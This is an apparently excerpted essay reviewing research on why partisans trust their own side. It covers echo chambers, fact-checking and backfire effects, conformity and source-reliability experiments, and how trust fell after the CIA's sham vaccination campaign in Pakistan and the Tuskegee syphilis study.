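People may get their values from their party. Woodard, in *What's Wrong With Partisan Deference?*, accepts that citizens have to defer to somebody, but argues against deferring to members of their own party. Van Doorn reports that Woodard draws on a finding by the political scientist Matthew Levendusky that when voters' positions no longer matched their party's, 53% changed their position to fit the party and only 28% changed party. If people took their values from a party, sharing those values is poor evidence that the party is reliable. Van Doorn replies that the voters may have deferred to leaders who knew more than they did. Levendusky's percentages can't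 settle this because they don't show why voters changed.

### When both sides reason the same way

A Democrat and a Republican can both follow the five steps and reach opposite conclusions. This is not a contradiction, since two detectives may find different planted evidence. But partisans who realise that their opponents reason the same way need grounds for thinking the method works better on their own side.

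Joshi argues in *An Epistemic Challenge for Modern Partisanship* that such grounds are hard to find. People's views on many issues cluster by party, even when the issues are as unrelated as gun control and climate change. Suppose that two parties disagree on ten unrelated yes-or-no questions and one party is right about nine. The other is then right about only one, whereas tossing a coin would get five right on average. Ignorance could explain getting five right, but not being reliably wrong, and Joshi thinks it is difficult to find a plausible psychological explanation for that.

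The difficulty is smaller for partisans who claim less. Someone who thinks their own party is right about six of the ten only has to believe the other party is right about four. Joshi's argument is therefore a good reason not to adopt a whole party line with confidence, but it is compatible with a slight preference for one's own side.

### Giving party too much weight

Millar (2023), in *Partisan Epistemology and Misplaced Trust*, agrees that partisans usually aim at the truth and that sharing a party with someone is some evidence of that person's competence and benevolence. Millar argues that partisans go wrong by giving this evidence too much weight when better evidence is available.

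The main example is a conservative deciding whether to trust Anthony Fauci, a leading government medical adviser during the Covid-19 pandemic, or Tucker Carlson, a conservative television host. The conservative may reasonably trust Carlson somewhat more, and Fauci somewhat less, because of their politics. But judging a vaccine takes training, which the conservative knows Fauci has and Carlson lacks. This difference is large enough that, even after a modest adjustment for politics, the conservative should still trust Fauci more about vaccines.

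The conservative might fear that Fauci is lying. Millar replies that Fauci's public statements also reach Democrats, whom he would presumably not want to mislead. If the conservative thinks Fauci would deceive his own side for a good cause, they should worry that Carlson would do the same.

Putting a dissenting scientist on Carlson's programme would not necessarily supply the missing expertise. Millar points out that viewers usually accept such experts because conservative commentators endorse them, or because the experts confirm what the commentators have already said. Neither reason shows that the expert is competent. This argument is most convincing when the difference in expertise is large and obvious. It is less helpful to someone choosing between two economists with similar qualifications, where shared values may be one of the few differences a layperson can see.

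### Checking how a group gets its information

In a thought experiment from Worsnip's paper, every economist at a party says that interest rates will rise. Their agreement seems like good evidence, but a guest who learns that someone at the door had every economist who disagreed taken away and shot should give it much less weight. A guest who doesn't know about the shootings has done nothing wrong by believing the consensus.

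People who read only news that suits their politics are filtering their own information, often without noticing. Worsnip concludes that they have a duty to follow sources with other political viewpoints. Telling them to choose unbiased sources isn't enough, because anyone who equates "unbiased" with "accurate" will think the sources they agree with are the unbiased ones.

If a thousand party members agree because they all listen to the same broadcaster, their agreement is no stronger evidence than the broadcaster's word alone. Van Doorn thinks an ordinary conservative can have good reason to defer to a network of like-minded people, because it seems to be connected to real experts. This depends on whether some members get their information independently, and whether the others would hear about it if those members changed their minds. A person can rely on a group and still be careful if they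 ask these questions and are ready to act on the answers.

### Echo chambers and hostile environments

Following the other side's news may not help people who have already learned to distrust it. Nguyen's *Hostile Epistemology* describes an echo chamber as a community that automatically dismisses anyone who disagrees as untrustworthy. Suppose its leader makes a claim and says the newspapers are corrupt and will deny it. When they do, the leader's prediction comes true. Members expected the denial whether the claim was true or false, so they learn nothing about the claim from it.

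Echo chambers are one example of what Nguyen calls a hostile environment, one that exploits people's mental weaknesses. He is most interested in weaknesses nobody can avoid, such as not having time to investigate everything. People therefore need a quick way to decide when to stop, and Nguyen suggests that many stop when a subject starts to feel clear. This often works, because things tend to feel clear once a person understands them. But someone who doesn't care about accuracy can design a theory purely to produce that feeling.

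Nguyen learned the principle from his mother, who told him when he was a child that fast food tasted better than her cooking because the people who made it didn't have to make it nutritious. No one needs to intend harm. A company that keeps adjusting its recipes towards whatever sells best may end up adding a lot of sugar and salt, and a website that keeps publishing whatever attracts the most readers could do harm in a similar way.

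People can change their shortcuts, but others can then exploit the new ones. Nguyen became suspicious of slick corporate talks, then encountered many rough-looking videos of somebody in a basement speaking into a webcam. He thinks people have a responsibility to respond to signs that they are wrong, although an echo chamber may hide those signs. He offers exploitation as a possible explanation for false beliefs but does not estimate how often it is the right one.

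### Faking the signs of trustworthiness

Even people who look for the right things in a source may be fooled. *Manufacturing the Illusion of Epistemic Trustworthiness* (Porter, 2024) draws on research suggesting that people look for ability, benevolence and integrity, and explains how a manipulator can fake all three. For example, a broadcaster can seem benevolent by claiming to be fighting a war to protect the audience, and principled by telling stories of personal sacrifice.

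A source can fake ability by encouraging people to check its claims. In 2015 Alex Jones, the host of the American show *InfoWars*, claimed that the government had used bombs on its own troops to turn them gay, and told new listeners to search for the story. They would have found reports by the BBC and the *Guardian* that the American military had considered developing such a weapon for use against its enemies. These reports did not support Jones's claim, but they were similar enough to it that a listener might conclude he was right.

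Porter argues that fact-checking may fail or backfire once someone trusts a manipulator. If the BBC contradicts Jones, a listener who believes him has a reason to distrust the BBC.

A calculation with invented numbers shows when this would make the false belief stronger. Suppose a listener with no opinion on a claim hears it from Jones, and thinks Jones is right 90% of the time. The listener is now 90% confident that the claim is true. The BBC then says the claim is false, and the listener's opinion of both sources stays the same.

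| How often the listener thinks the BBC is right | Confidence in the claim after the correction |
|---|---|
| 60% | 86% |
| 50% | 90% |
| 30% | 95% |

The correction backfires only if the listener thinks the BBC is wrong more often than right. That is a much stronger opinion than thinking the BBC is unreliable, but people might well hold it in an echo chamber whose members regard all outsiders as liars.

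Porter cites a 2010 study by Nyhan and Reifler in which corrections often failed and sometimes backfired, strengthening the false belief. But Porter also cites a 2017 experiment in which Swire and colleagues told people which of Donald Trump's campaign statements were false, and even his supporters then believed those statements less. Wood and Porter (a different Porter) looked for backfire on 52 issues in *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019) and did not find it, so it seems to be rare. Porter proposes instead attacking the manipulator's credibility, for instance by showing that Jones does not care about his audience, but offers no experiment comparing this with ordinary fact-checking.

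### What tests of the two accounts have found

Experiments cannot easily distinguish wanting to belong from wanting the truth. Millar discusses an attempt by Bayes and colleagues (2020), who made some Republicans worry about threats to their group before telling them that most Republicans accept climate change. The worry did not significantly increase the message's effect. Even if it had, Millar notes, it might have done so by making people think about what Republicans agree on, which they could take as evidence.

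Other researchers have paid people for correct answers. Van Doorn reports that in experiments by Bullock and colleagues (2015), small payments reduced the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers to factual questions by at least 60%. Prior and colleagues (2015) found that payments also significantly reduced partisan differences in answers about the economy.

If the gap came entirely from sincere trust in different sources, payments should have made little difference, because people would already have been giving the answers they thought were right. Van Doorn and Levy think many people give false answers to show support for their side. When researchers showed Americans unlabelled photographs of the crowds at Barack Obama's and Donald Trump's inaugurations, some Trump voters said the obviously smaller Trump crowd was the larger one. Levy also suggests that money makes some people examine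 an answer and realise they never quite believed it. But the effect of payments also fits Kahan's account, because a payment gives people a reason to put accuracy ahead of belonging.

The payments therefore show that surveys can exaggerate factual disagreement, but they do not explain why people trust their own side when they do believe it. Some partisan beliefs seem sincere. Millar cites studies in which techniques to discourage insincere answers did not reduce the number of Republicans who endorsed false claims about Covid-19 and the 2020 election.

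Experiments on the influence of party leaders give some support to the view that partisans want the truth. Van Doorn reports that Tappin and colleagues (2023) showed Trump and Biden voters persuasive messages about policies. The messages changed participants' attitudes by a similar amount whether or not they learned that their own leader disagreed. Fowler and Howell (2023) found that people sometimes moved towards the position of the opposing party's leader. But in an earlier experiment that Millar describes, party endorsements led people to favour the weaker of two arguments. All three experiments concerned policy, where there may be no correct answer.

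Van Doorn reports that in a study by Bago and colleagues (2023), thinking harder about climate change brought people's judgments of new information closer to their earlier beliefs about the climate, but did not increase the influence of political party. This finding counts against the idea that people reason mainly to defend their group. However, people may have taken those earlier beliefs from their group.

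A more direct test is to show people how accurate each source has been. Marks and colleagues (2019) let participants learn both the politics of possible advisers and how well each adviser sorted unfamiliar shapes. Participants still tended to prefer advisers who shared their politics, even though politics was irrelevant to the task. Van Doorn suggests that participants may have expected political opponents to take a trivial task less seriously or to mislead them. This explanation is weakened by the fact that participants could also see the advisers' results.

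Researchers could separate the two accounts more clearly by using political questions with known answers, showing participants each source's record, and paying them for accuracy. They could then vary whether fellow party members see which source each participant chooses. People who want the truth should switch to the more accurate source either way, while people protecting their standing should switch more readily in private.

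## Turning to one's own group under uncertainty

The tribal hypothesis claims that partisans trust their own side more as their sources get worse, whether or not they have good reasons to. Several theories in psychology seem to predict this, because people who are unsure often turn to a group. But the theories disagree about what people have to be unsure of and whether the group has to be their own. Political scientists have studied whose advice partisans take and how people who distrust the press form opinions. Most of this research varied how uncertain people were or which party a source belonged to, but not how reliable the sources were, so it supports the hypothesis less directly than it may seem to.

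### Wanting a definite answer

Need for closure is the desire for a definite answer rather than uncertainty. Some people have more of it than others, but circumstances can increase it in anyone. The University of Maryland's *The Need for Closure* mentions time pressure, fatigue, noise and alcohol, all of which make it harder to process information. For instance, a committee that has to choose a supplier by five o'clock has little patience with a member who wants more quotes.

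People with a high need for closure want definite answers, which a group can provide if its members agree with one another. In *Groups as epistemic providers* (2006), the psychologist Arie Kruglanski and colleagues argue that this need therefore makes people "group-centric", meaning that they press other members to agree, favour their own group, reject dissenters, encourage autocratic leaders and resist changes to the group's norms. According to the paper, laboratory and field research confirms these predictions. In *Group-centric attitudes mediate the relationship between need for closure and intergroup hostility*, Dugas, Schori-Eyal and colleagues report four studies in which people with a greater need for closure tended to glorify their own group more, and those who glorified it more also tended to support extreme measures against its perceived enemies. These are correlations, so they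 cannot show which came first.

Unreliable sources might increase the need for closure as noise does, but the two may not have the same effect. Noise makes it harder to think, whereas a person with an unreliable newspaper can still think clearly but lacks good evidence.

A definite answer can also come from outside the group. Dawson, Bista and Wilson (2025), in *Is trust a zero-sum game?*, point out that people who lose trust in one source still want answers. If wanting answers is their only motive, they should trust every alternative source more, whether or not it is on their side.

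### Uncertainty about oneself

According to the social psychologist Michael Hogg's uncertainty-identity theory, identifying with a group helps people who are unsure who they are or how others will treat them. They learn how members think and behave, and what they can expect from other people. For example, a miner who has just lost his job might feel closer to his union, his church or a political party.

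The theory applies only to uncertainty that affects a person's sense of self. Contradictory reports about whether a mine will close might create this uncertainty in a reader who has always thought of himself as a miner, but doubts about a newspaper's unemployment figures normally wouldn't. So if sources became less reliable, people's attachment to their groups should increase over some subjects and hardly at all over others.

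Feeling attached to a group is also different from in-group reliance. The miner could feel closer to his union and still doubt its coal price forecast.

### Copying others when unsure

People may also copy others because the others might know better. In an experiment by Muzafer Sherif, people in a dark room estimated how far a point of light was moving. Because it was hard to tell, their estimates drifted towards those of the people around them. According to a Macmillan textbook, they were using other people's estimates as information, not just trying to get along. This kind of influence generally changes what people privately believe.

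Baron, Vandello and Brunsman (1996), in *The Forgotten Variable in Conformity Research*, tested whether people conform less when they have more reason to be accurate. Participants heard wrong answers from people secretly working for the researchers. Incentives for accuracy made participants conform less when the task was easy but more when it was difficult, a result the researchers found in two studies.

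A calculation with invented numbers shows why both reactions make sense. Suppose yes and no are equally likely to be correct before anyone answers a question. Someone then gives one answer, and three friends all give the opposite one.

| The person's own accuracy | The friends | Chance that the friends are right |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | Judge independently, each 80% accurate | 39% |
| 60% | Judge independently, each 80% accurate | 98% |
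| 60% | Judge independently, each 60% accurate | 69% |
| 60% | All repeat one source that is 60% accurate | 50% |

Someone who badly wants to be right should ignore their group when a question is easy and follow it when the question is hard. People who conform more on difficult questions may therefore still care about the truth. In Baron and colleagues' experiment, conforming led participants to wrong answers because the researchers had arranged for the others in the group to be wrong.

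But the table also shows that copying becomes less useful when bad sources affect everybody. If the friends' accuracy also falls to 60%, their unanimous answer is right only 69% of the time. If they all read the same newspaper, their answer is no better than a coin toss. People who understood this would copy their friends less as sources got worse, but they could easily miss that their friends were also badly informed.

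BCcampus' *Influencing and Conforming* notes that people rely on reporters, scientists, doctors and lawyers as well as friends, because they think these people know more. Copying others when unsure would therefore lead people to favour their own group only if they expected its members to be better informed.

### Asking political allies about shapes

In *Epistemic spillovers*, Marks, Copland and colleagues (2019) tested whether people have this expectation even when politics is irrelevant. They asked Americans to decide whether coloured shapes were "blaps". No rule separated blaps from other shapes, so participants working alone could only guess.

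Participants first learned about four sources, which they thought were earlier participants but were computer programs. Two sources agreed with the participant on 80% of political statements and two on 20%. Within each pair, one was right on 80% of the shapes and the other on 50%. Participants saw 20 of each source's answers about shapes and found out whether each was correct. They then judged 120 new shapes, choosing each time which of two sources to consult. They had to remember the sources' records, which were no longer on the screen.

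| Source | Share of choices, experiment 1 (97 people) | Share of choices, experiment 2 (101 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate ally | 33% | 33% |
| Inaccurate ally | 30% | 27% |
| Accurate opponent | 24% | 23% |
| Inaccurate opponent | 13% | 18% |

If participants had no preference, they would have consulted each source 25% of the time. They favoured accurate sources in both experiments, but they also favoured political allies, and politics had a somewhat larger effect than accuracy. In experiment 1, they consulted the inaccurate ally more than the accurate opponent. In experiment 2, this difference was small enough to be due to chance.

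Participants seem to have sincerely misjudged the sources. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the inaccurate ally's competence with shapes at 69 and the accurate opponent's at 63 in experiment 1, and at 67 and 62 in experiment 2. Marks and colleagues attribute this to the halo effect, in which a good opinion of someone in one area spreads to another.

The experiments varied accuracy, so they also provide a rough test of the tribal hypothesis. If people rely more on their own side when sources are bad, politics should have mattered more in the choice between inaccurate sources. In experiment 1, the ally's lead over the opponent was 9 points when both were accurate and 17 points when both were inaccurate, as the hypothesis predicts. In experiment 2, the leads were 10 and 9 points respectively, so the pattern did not repeat.

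The experiments may exaggerate the effect of politics. Only participants who could reliably say which sources were more similar to them went on to the second stage. This requirement excluded 57 of 154 people in experiment 1 and 85 of 186 in experiment 2. Participants didn't have to pass a similar test on which sources were accurate, so those who remained had paid attention to the sources' politics but not necessarily to the shapes.

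Zhang and Rand (2023), in *Sincere or motivated?*, point out that participants in these experiments chose whom to hear from, so the results cannot show how much the same advice would have influenced them if it had come from the other side. Zhang and Rand therefore assigned advisers at random. They asked 3,206 Americans to rate the accuracy of nonpolitical headlines, such as one about a cardiologist who criticised the keto diet. Participants then saw a rating from a Trump voter or a Biden voter and could revise their own. The advice always matched the average verdict of professional fact-checkers.

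When little money was at stake, Democrats moved 69% less towards the advice if it came from a Republican. Republicans responded about equally to advisers from either party. Raising the maximum bonus from one cent to $10 did not reduce the Democrats' bias, which suggests that they weren't knowingly rejecting good advice because they disliked its source. They believed that Democrats were better at the task, although the two parties' initial ratings were almost equally accurate.

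This belief was easy to change. Zhang and Rand told participants that one party had done better in 17 out of 20 comparisons. Participants' confidence in their own party rose by about 12 percentage points when they were told it had done better, and shifted towards the other party by about 19 points when they were told that party had. This supports the view that partisans want the truth and expect their own side to have it. It doesn't show that worse sources make them more partisan, because the advice was equally good in every condition.

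A 2026 study by Tyler Hubeny and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin suggests that motivation matters too. They removed real politics from their experiment so that participants didn't start with years of one-sided reading, and still found partisan bias. Hubeny discusses the question in the Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?*, which concludes that beliefs depend on more than the facts people have seen.

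### Corrections from the other side

If people rely on their own group, they should be slower to accept a correction from opponents. Diego Reinero, Elizabeth Harris and colleagues compared fact-checks from political allies and opponents. According to Berger's summary, fact-checks helped a little on average, but partisanship had a much larger effect, and a fact-check from the other side was 52% more likely to backfire. Duke, who worked on the study, says in *Partisan Bias Swamps Fact Checks* that corrections usually work but not well enough to overcome tribalism.

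The 52% is a relative increase, so if fact-checks from allies backfired for 10 people in 100, those from opponents would backfire for about 15. Most people could still accept the correction or ignore it. According to Nyhan (2021), corrections usually make people's beliefs at least somewhat more accurate, but the improvement often fades.

In other experiments, the source's party had a smaller effect. *Processing political misinformation*, the 2017 study that corrected Donald Trump's campaign statements, attributed the corrections to Democrats, Republicans or a nonpartisan source. Corrections attributed to Republicans worked best, but the source accounted for less than 1% of the variation in belief, and participants' own politics mattered far more. *Partisan Fact-Checkers' Warnings Can Effectively Correct Individuals' Misbeliefs About Political Misinformation* (2025) concluded that warnings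 from fact-checkers who lean liberal or conservative can correct false beliefs.

It is also unclear why Republican corrections of Trump worked best. Republican participants may have trusted their own side, or people may have reasoned that a Republican has little to gain by contradicting Trump. The 2025 paper describes a study that supports the second explanation, in which Berinsky (2015) found that corrections of political rumours worked better when they came from unlikely sources, whatever the listener's ideology. A listener who wants to know the truth has good reason to take such corrections seriously.

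*Partisan motivated reasoning and misinformation in the media* found that participants did not blindly judge an article excerpt by its outlet, whatever their own party or ideology. They saw the excerpt under the name of CNN, Fox News or no outlet. It had no obvious slant and gave no clear clue to whether it was true, which is when partisans should rely most on a source's politics. All these experiments varied the source but not how often it had been right.

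### Distrust of the press and party loyalty

In *Why It Matters that People Distrust the Media*, the political scientist Jonathan Ladd (2012) reports that people who distrust the media resist new messages about the state of the country and rely instead on their existing beliefs and partisanship. He also used an experiment and panel data (repeated surveys of the same people), and concluded that distrust itself makes beliefs more partisan, rather than committed partisans simply being more likely to dislike the press.

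This can happen without anyone becoming more loyal. Suppose a Republican president is in office and a newspaper reports that unemployment has risen. Before reading the report, a Republican thinks there is a 20% chance that unemployment rose, and a Democrat thinks the chance is 80% (both numbers are invented). The table shows what they believe after reading it.

| How often both think the newspaper is right | Republican | Democrat | Gap |
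|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 69% | 97% | 28 points |
| 60% | 27% | 86% | 58 points |
| 50% | 20% | 80% | 60 points |

If both people trust the newspaper, its report removes more than half of the original 60-point gap between their opinions, but almost all of the gap remains if they don't. Their opinions then depend more on party because the newspaper has lost its influence, not because either of them has turned to their party for guidance. Someone reading a survey taken after the report could easily mistake this for growing tribalism.

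Besides ignoring the mainstream press, Americans who came to distrust it turned to partisan alternatives, according to a summary of Ladd's book on the subject. Worse journalism need not have caused their distrust. In Good Authority's *Why don't people trust the media anymore?*, Ladd argues that polarization gave party leaders a reason to discredit the mainstream press so that their supporters would ignore unwelcome news. In his survey experiments, tabloid-style coverage also lowered trust. His evidence is therefore about perceived degradation of the press, and it suggests that partisanship can cause the distrust that later strengthens partisanship.

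In *Misinformation in action* (2020), Ognyanova, Lazer and colleagues surveyed 3,000 Americans shortly before and after the 2018 midterm elections, and 227 of them agreed to install software that recorded the websites they visited. Visiting at least one fake news site predicted a 5% fall in trust in the media, a 4% rise in trust in political institutions, and an 8% rise in trust in Congress.

Political trust rose among moderates and conservatives who had visited fake news sites, while strong liberals who had visited them trusted the government less. Most of the fake news was right-leaning, and Republicans controlled the White House and both houses of Congress. Ognyanova and colleagues suggest that conservatives believed the stories and liberals rejected them.

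If so, the conservatives had accepted false information that suited their party, rather than losing faith in their information and falling back on the party. The researchers also did not assign anyone to read fake news, so people who were already losing trust in the media may have sought it out. Ognyanova and colleagues reduced this problem by accounting for people's earlier levels of trust, and found that reading legitimate right-leaning news did not predict a similar fall in media trust. They still caution that the relationship may not be causal.

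### When people can learn which side is reliable

*Facts Over Partisanship* (2025) reports three experiments that provide a stronger test. Participants repeatedly received messages from members of their own party or the other party. Some sources were more reliable than others, and participants then found out how reliable each had been.

At first, participants gave more weight to sources from their own party, especially if they had strong feelings about the two parties. As they gained experience, this bias shrank or even reversed, and they learned to follow reliable sources from either party. Neither paying them for accuracy nor using political instead of neutral information changed how they learned. *Motivated reasoning or biased prior impressions* (Lois, Tsakas and Riedl, 2023), an earlier report of two experiments, found the same pattern.

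One result does fit the tribal hypothesis. Participants learned less well when it was harder to tell how reliable the sources were. Since they began by favouring their own party, they would presumably keep that bias for longer under those conditions. But the experiments don't show that greater uncertainty made people more partisan than they were at the start.

*Mechanisms of mistrust* (Schulz, Streicher and colleagues, 2025) shows which sources become hard to judge when feedback gets worse. Participants imagined living on an alien planet, where news stations advised them on whether a green or a blue policy was better. Some stations were helpful, some gave random advice, some usually recommended the wrong policy, and some favoured blue. In the first experiment, 123 American adults found out after each report which policy was better. They learned to ignore the random stations and to do the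 opposite of what the misleading ones recommended.

When feedback was less reliable, participants still learned about the stations but had trouble noticing the biased one's slant. The planet had no political groups, so participants couldn't turn to their own side. Still, the result fits Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang's model, in which people who rarely learn the truth overrate sources that share their bias.

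Other experiments found that party labels can interfere with learning. *Evidence resistance in polarized information environments* describes two experiments in which 735 people judged political headlines from a reliable and an unreliable source before and after a fact-check. Participants revised their beliefs about the headlines nearly as much as the evidence justified. They were slower to change their trust in the sources, especially if the sources had party labels or the fact-check contradicted the participants' politics. Someone might therefore accept that a story was false but still trust the outlet that published it.

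*Facts Over Partisanship*, by contrast, found that party labels did not affect learning. One possible reason for the difference is that participants in *Evidence resistance* had to trust a fact-check about a political headline. The more their task resembled ordinary news, the less conclusive they may have found the feedback.

Outside the laboratory, people may also never learn how reliable the other side's sources are, because they avoid them. *Group Identity and Belief Formation* reports online experiments with a representative sample of Americans at the time of the 2020 presidential election. Participants started with biased beliefs, avoided sources from the other side, and gave too little weight to new information.

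All these experiments varied how reliable the sources were or how easily participants could judge their reliability. None of them let people rely on a good source for a while and then made it worse to see whether they turned to their own side. Marks and colleagues, for example, kept each source's accuracy the same throughout. This is a serious gap in the evidence for the tribal hypothesis, which is about what people do after a source they trusted becomes less reliable.

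### When one source makes a serious error

Dawson and colleagues come closest to filling this gap. In three experiments, 2,951 Republicans and Democrats read about a government health agency, a fringe news site that opposed the mainstream, and a sports blog. Some then read that one of these sources had confidently given false information about health and later retracted it. A control group read about the Academy Awards instead.

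The experiments in 2022 and August 2023 used an invented story about a chemical in food. The January 2023 experiment used the true story of how the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency, first questioned the value of masks against Covid-19 and then recommended them. The table shows trust on a scale from 1 to 7, first in the control group and then among people who read about the health agency's error.

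| Source | Food chemical, 2022 | Masks, January 2023 | Food chemical, August 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health agency | 5.10, 4.71 | 5.08, 4.74 | 5.22, 3.90 |
| Fringe news site | 3.24, 3.15 | 3.22, 3.11 | 4.40, 4.00 |
| Sports blog | 3.95, 3.45 | 3.18, 3.14 | 4.55, 3.96 |

Trust in the health agency fell in every experiment, but trust in the fringe site never rose. Under the tribal hypothesis, at least Republicans, who generally trusted the agency less and the site more, should have moved towards the site. In the August 2023 experiment, the researchers told participants that all three sources shared their politics. Trust in the site still fell, although the site had done nothing wrong. The smaller falls in the other experiments, of about 0.1 points or less, could be due to chance.

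Participants also rated 18 or more other sources, including Fox News, Breitbart, their local church, their favourite podcasts, and their friends and family. None of these gained trust in any of the experiments, whichever source had made the error. The researchers found the same pattern when they looked only at how likely people were to use the three main sources. The results fit general scepticism better than a retreat to one's own group, although the experiments didn't measure whether people became worse at telling true claims from false ones.

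Trust in friends and family stayed the same while trust in the health agency fell, so people might now side with friends and family more often when the two sources disagree. To test this, researchers would have to give participants conflicting claims from the agency and from their friends and ask which they believed.

*How news coverage of misinformation shapes perceptions and trust* (Thorson, 2024) reports two experiments in which reading news coverage about misinformation made people trust news on social media less and print news more. Thorson thinks the coverage reminded people of the value of traditional journalistic standards. It had no measurable effect on trust in politics. After this general warning about misinformation, people favoured a kind of outlet rather than a party.

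Dawson and colleagues found one pattern that resembles taking sides. In the experiment on masks, people who thought the CDC was more influenced by politics trusted it much less (correlation −0.60) and trusted the fringe site more (0.43). People may have turned to the site because they thought the CDC was political, or the site's supporters may have been more inclined to call the CDC political. Dawson and colleagues suggest that a single error may lower trust in general, while a longer conflict pushes people towards opposing sources. An experiment that lasts a few minutes cannot test this, but there are historical cases in which institutions deceived people for years before the public found out.

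## What happened when trusted sources were found to deceive

In July 2011, *The Guardian* reported that the CIA had used a vaccination campaign in Pakistan as cover in its search for Osama bin Laden. Parents who had let a vaccinator into their home now had good reason to wonder whom she worked for. Cases like this show how people respond over months and years when their health is at stake. But the deception did not affect people at random, so researchers have to separate its effects from other differences between the people it affected and everyone else.

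### How far distrust should spread

Good evidence that a source is unreliable justifies distrusting it, and can also count against other sources, depending on what they have in common with the first.

Suppose a parent thinks there is a 95% chance that spies never pose as vaccinators, and a 5% chance that they do so in one campaign out of 20 (the numbers are invented). The chance that the next campaign is a front for spies is then 0.25%. One proven case rules out the first possibility, so the chance rises to 5%. The parent then has good reason to be much more suspicious of other vaccinators, even though 19 campaigns out of 20 would still be genuine.

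The case is much weaker evidence against the vaccine, because spies who only want to get into a house don't need a harmful vaccine. It is weaker still as evidence that the local doctor can't treat a fever, so a parent who stops taking a feverish child to the doctor is more distrustful than the evidence supports.

### The sham vaccination campaign in Pakistan

The CIA suspected that bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad and wanted DNA from the children there to compare with that of his sister, who had died in Boston. It recruited a Pakistani doctor, Shakil Afridi, who hired health workers to vaccinate children against hepatitis B but didn't tell the workers the real purpose. They started in a poor neighbourhood in March 2011, then moved to the suburb where the compound stood. The vaccine was safe, as far as anyone knows. It is still unclear whether the workers obtained any DNA from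 the compound.

After the story broke, the Pakistani Taliban accused vaccinators of spying and claimed that polio campaigns were a plot to sterilise Muslims. *In Vaccines We Trust?* (Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann, 2021) estimates how the disclosure and the propaganda together affected vaccination. It uses survey records of 18,795 young children and counts a child as vaccinated only if the interviewer saw the vaccination recorded on the child's card.

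Parents who have their children vaccinated against polio mostly do so in the child's first three months. Parents of children born after July 2011 could therefore have heard the news before deciding, whereas parents of children born before March 2011 had mostly decided already. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann compared these two groups across districts with different vote shares for a coalition of Islamist parties in 2008, many of whose voters sympathised with the Taliban.

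For example, suppose vaccination rose from 45% to 47% in a district with few Islamist voters and fell from 40% to 32% in a district with many. The second district lost 8 points while the first gained 2, so the estimated effect would be a relative fall of 10 points. This method removes the effect of lasting differences between districts, such as remoteness, and of changes that affected the whole country equally.

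The table shows the estimates for the first dose of each vaccine. A standard deviation measures how much Islamist support typically varied between districts.

| Vaccine | Average vaccination rate | Relative fall per standard deviation of Islamist support | Fall as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polio | 42.0% | 5.8 points | 14% |
| Diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus | 45.3% | 5.4 points | 12% |
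| Measles | 27.8% | 5.4 points | 19% |

In the quarter of districts with the least Islamist support, children's vaccination rates at each age were similar before and after the disclosure. Pakistan's mainstream media had covered the ruse well, so many parents in those districts must have heard about it. Learning that a real vaccination campaign had been a front does not seem to have been enough to deter many of them. However, the main estimates compare districts with one another, so they would not show an equal fall in vaccination everywhere.

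### Whom Pakistani parents believed

Vaccination fell more in districts where more people ignored or distrusted mainstream media, and in districts where a larger share of people both supported the Taliban and got their news mainly from religious leaders. The Taliban's sterilisation rumour was often about girls in particular, and polio vaccination fell by 7.3 points for girls, compared with 4.5 for boys. These patterns suggest that many parents relied on their in-group, taking their view of vaccines from leaders they already followed.

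It is less clear whether the scandal made parents rely on those leaders more than before. The figures on media use come from a 2013 survey, taken after the disclosure, so they can't show who had changed sources. Parents may have trusted the same clerics all along and heard a more alarming message from them after the scandal.

Even parents who only wanted the truth had some reason to take the Taliban more seriously. In a June 2012 edict, the Taliban warned that polio workers "could also be spies" and cited Afridi's case. That much was true. Someone who judges sources by their record would trust the Taliban somewhat more because of it, though not enough to believe that the vaccine causes infertility.

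Vaccination seems to have fallen mainly because parents wanted the vaccines less, rather than because they had fewer chances to vaccinate or were afraid to. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann found that the number and size of vaccination drives changed similarly in districts with more and less Islamist support. The Taliban's campaign of killing health workers began in July 2012, just as the main sample ends, and the sample excludes the tribal areas where violence was worst. Accounting for local conflict involving the Taliban did not change the estimates.

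Parents' distrust spread beyond vaccinators. In districts with more Islamist support, parents became less likely to consult a doctor about a sick child and more likely to turn to spiritualists, homeopaths or chemists. The use of traditional birth attendants rose by 3.8 percentage points for each standard deviation increase in Islamist support. But the number of births in health facilities did not change, so parents had not given up on formal medicine altogether.

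Each additional standard deviation of Islamist support was associated with about 0.8 more polio cases per district each year, enough to nearly double the average.

Children born after mid-2012 were less affected. Around that time, vaccinators began involving local religious leaders and carrying books and videos of religious rulings that called the vaccines safe and compatible with Islam. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann think this may explain the recovery, but they could not test it separately. If so, parents were still following religious leaders, some of whom now gave better advice.

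### The Tuskegee syphilis study

In Pakistan, spies used health workers without harming the children those workers vaccinated, but in the Tuskegee study the doctors themselves deceived their patients, and many died as a result.

From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service observed several hundred poor Black men with syphilis around Tuskegee, in Macon County, Alabama, to see how the disease developed without treatment. Doctors told the men they had "bad blood" and let them think they were being treated. The doctors withheld penicillin, which had become the standard treatment by the mid-1940s, and discouraged the men from seeing other doctors. For taking part, the men got hot meals and money towards their burial. The study ended after Jean Heller exposed it for the Associated Press.

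In *Tuskegee and the Health of Black Men*, Alsan and Wanamaker (2016) examined whether the news made Black men avoid doctors and die earlier. They focused on men aged 45 to 74, who benefit most from routine care for chronic diseases. They measured how the gaps in doctor visits and deaths between Black and white men changed after 1972, and whether they changed more near Tuskegee. They also compared Black men with Black women, who would have faced many of the same local barriers to care.

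The table shows the estimated change for Black men for each standard deviation closer to Tuskegee, which is about 700 to 800 kilometres.

| Outcome after 1972 | Compared with white men | Compared with Black women |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts with doctors outside hospital, per year | 1.29 fewer | 0.97 fewer |
| Death rate from all causes, adjusted for age | About 3.5% higher | About 7% higher |
| Death rate from chronic diseases | About 5% higher | About 9% higher |

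Black men nearer Tuskegee also became less likely to go into hospital, but stayed longer when they did. This would make sense if they put off treatment until they were more seriously ill. Alsan and Wanamaker estimated that the disclosure shortened the life expectancy of 45-year-old Black men by up to 1.4 years, about 35% of the gap between them and white men in 1980.

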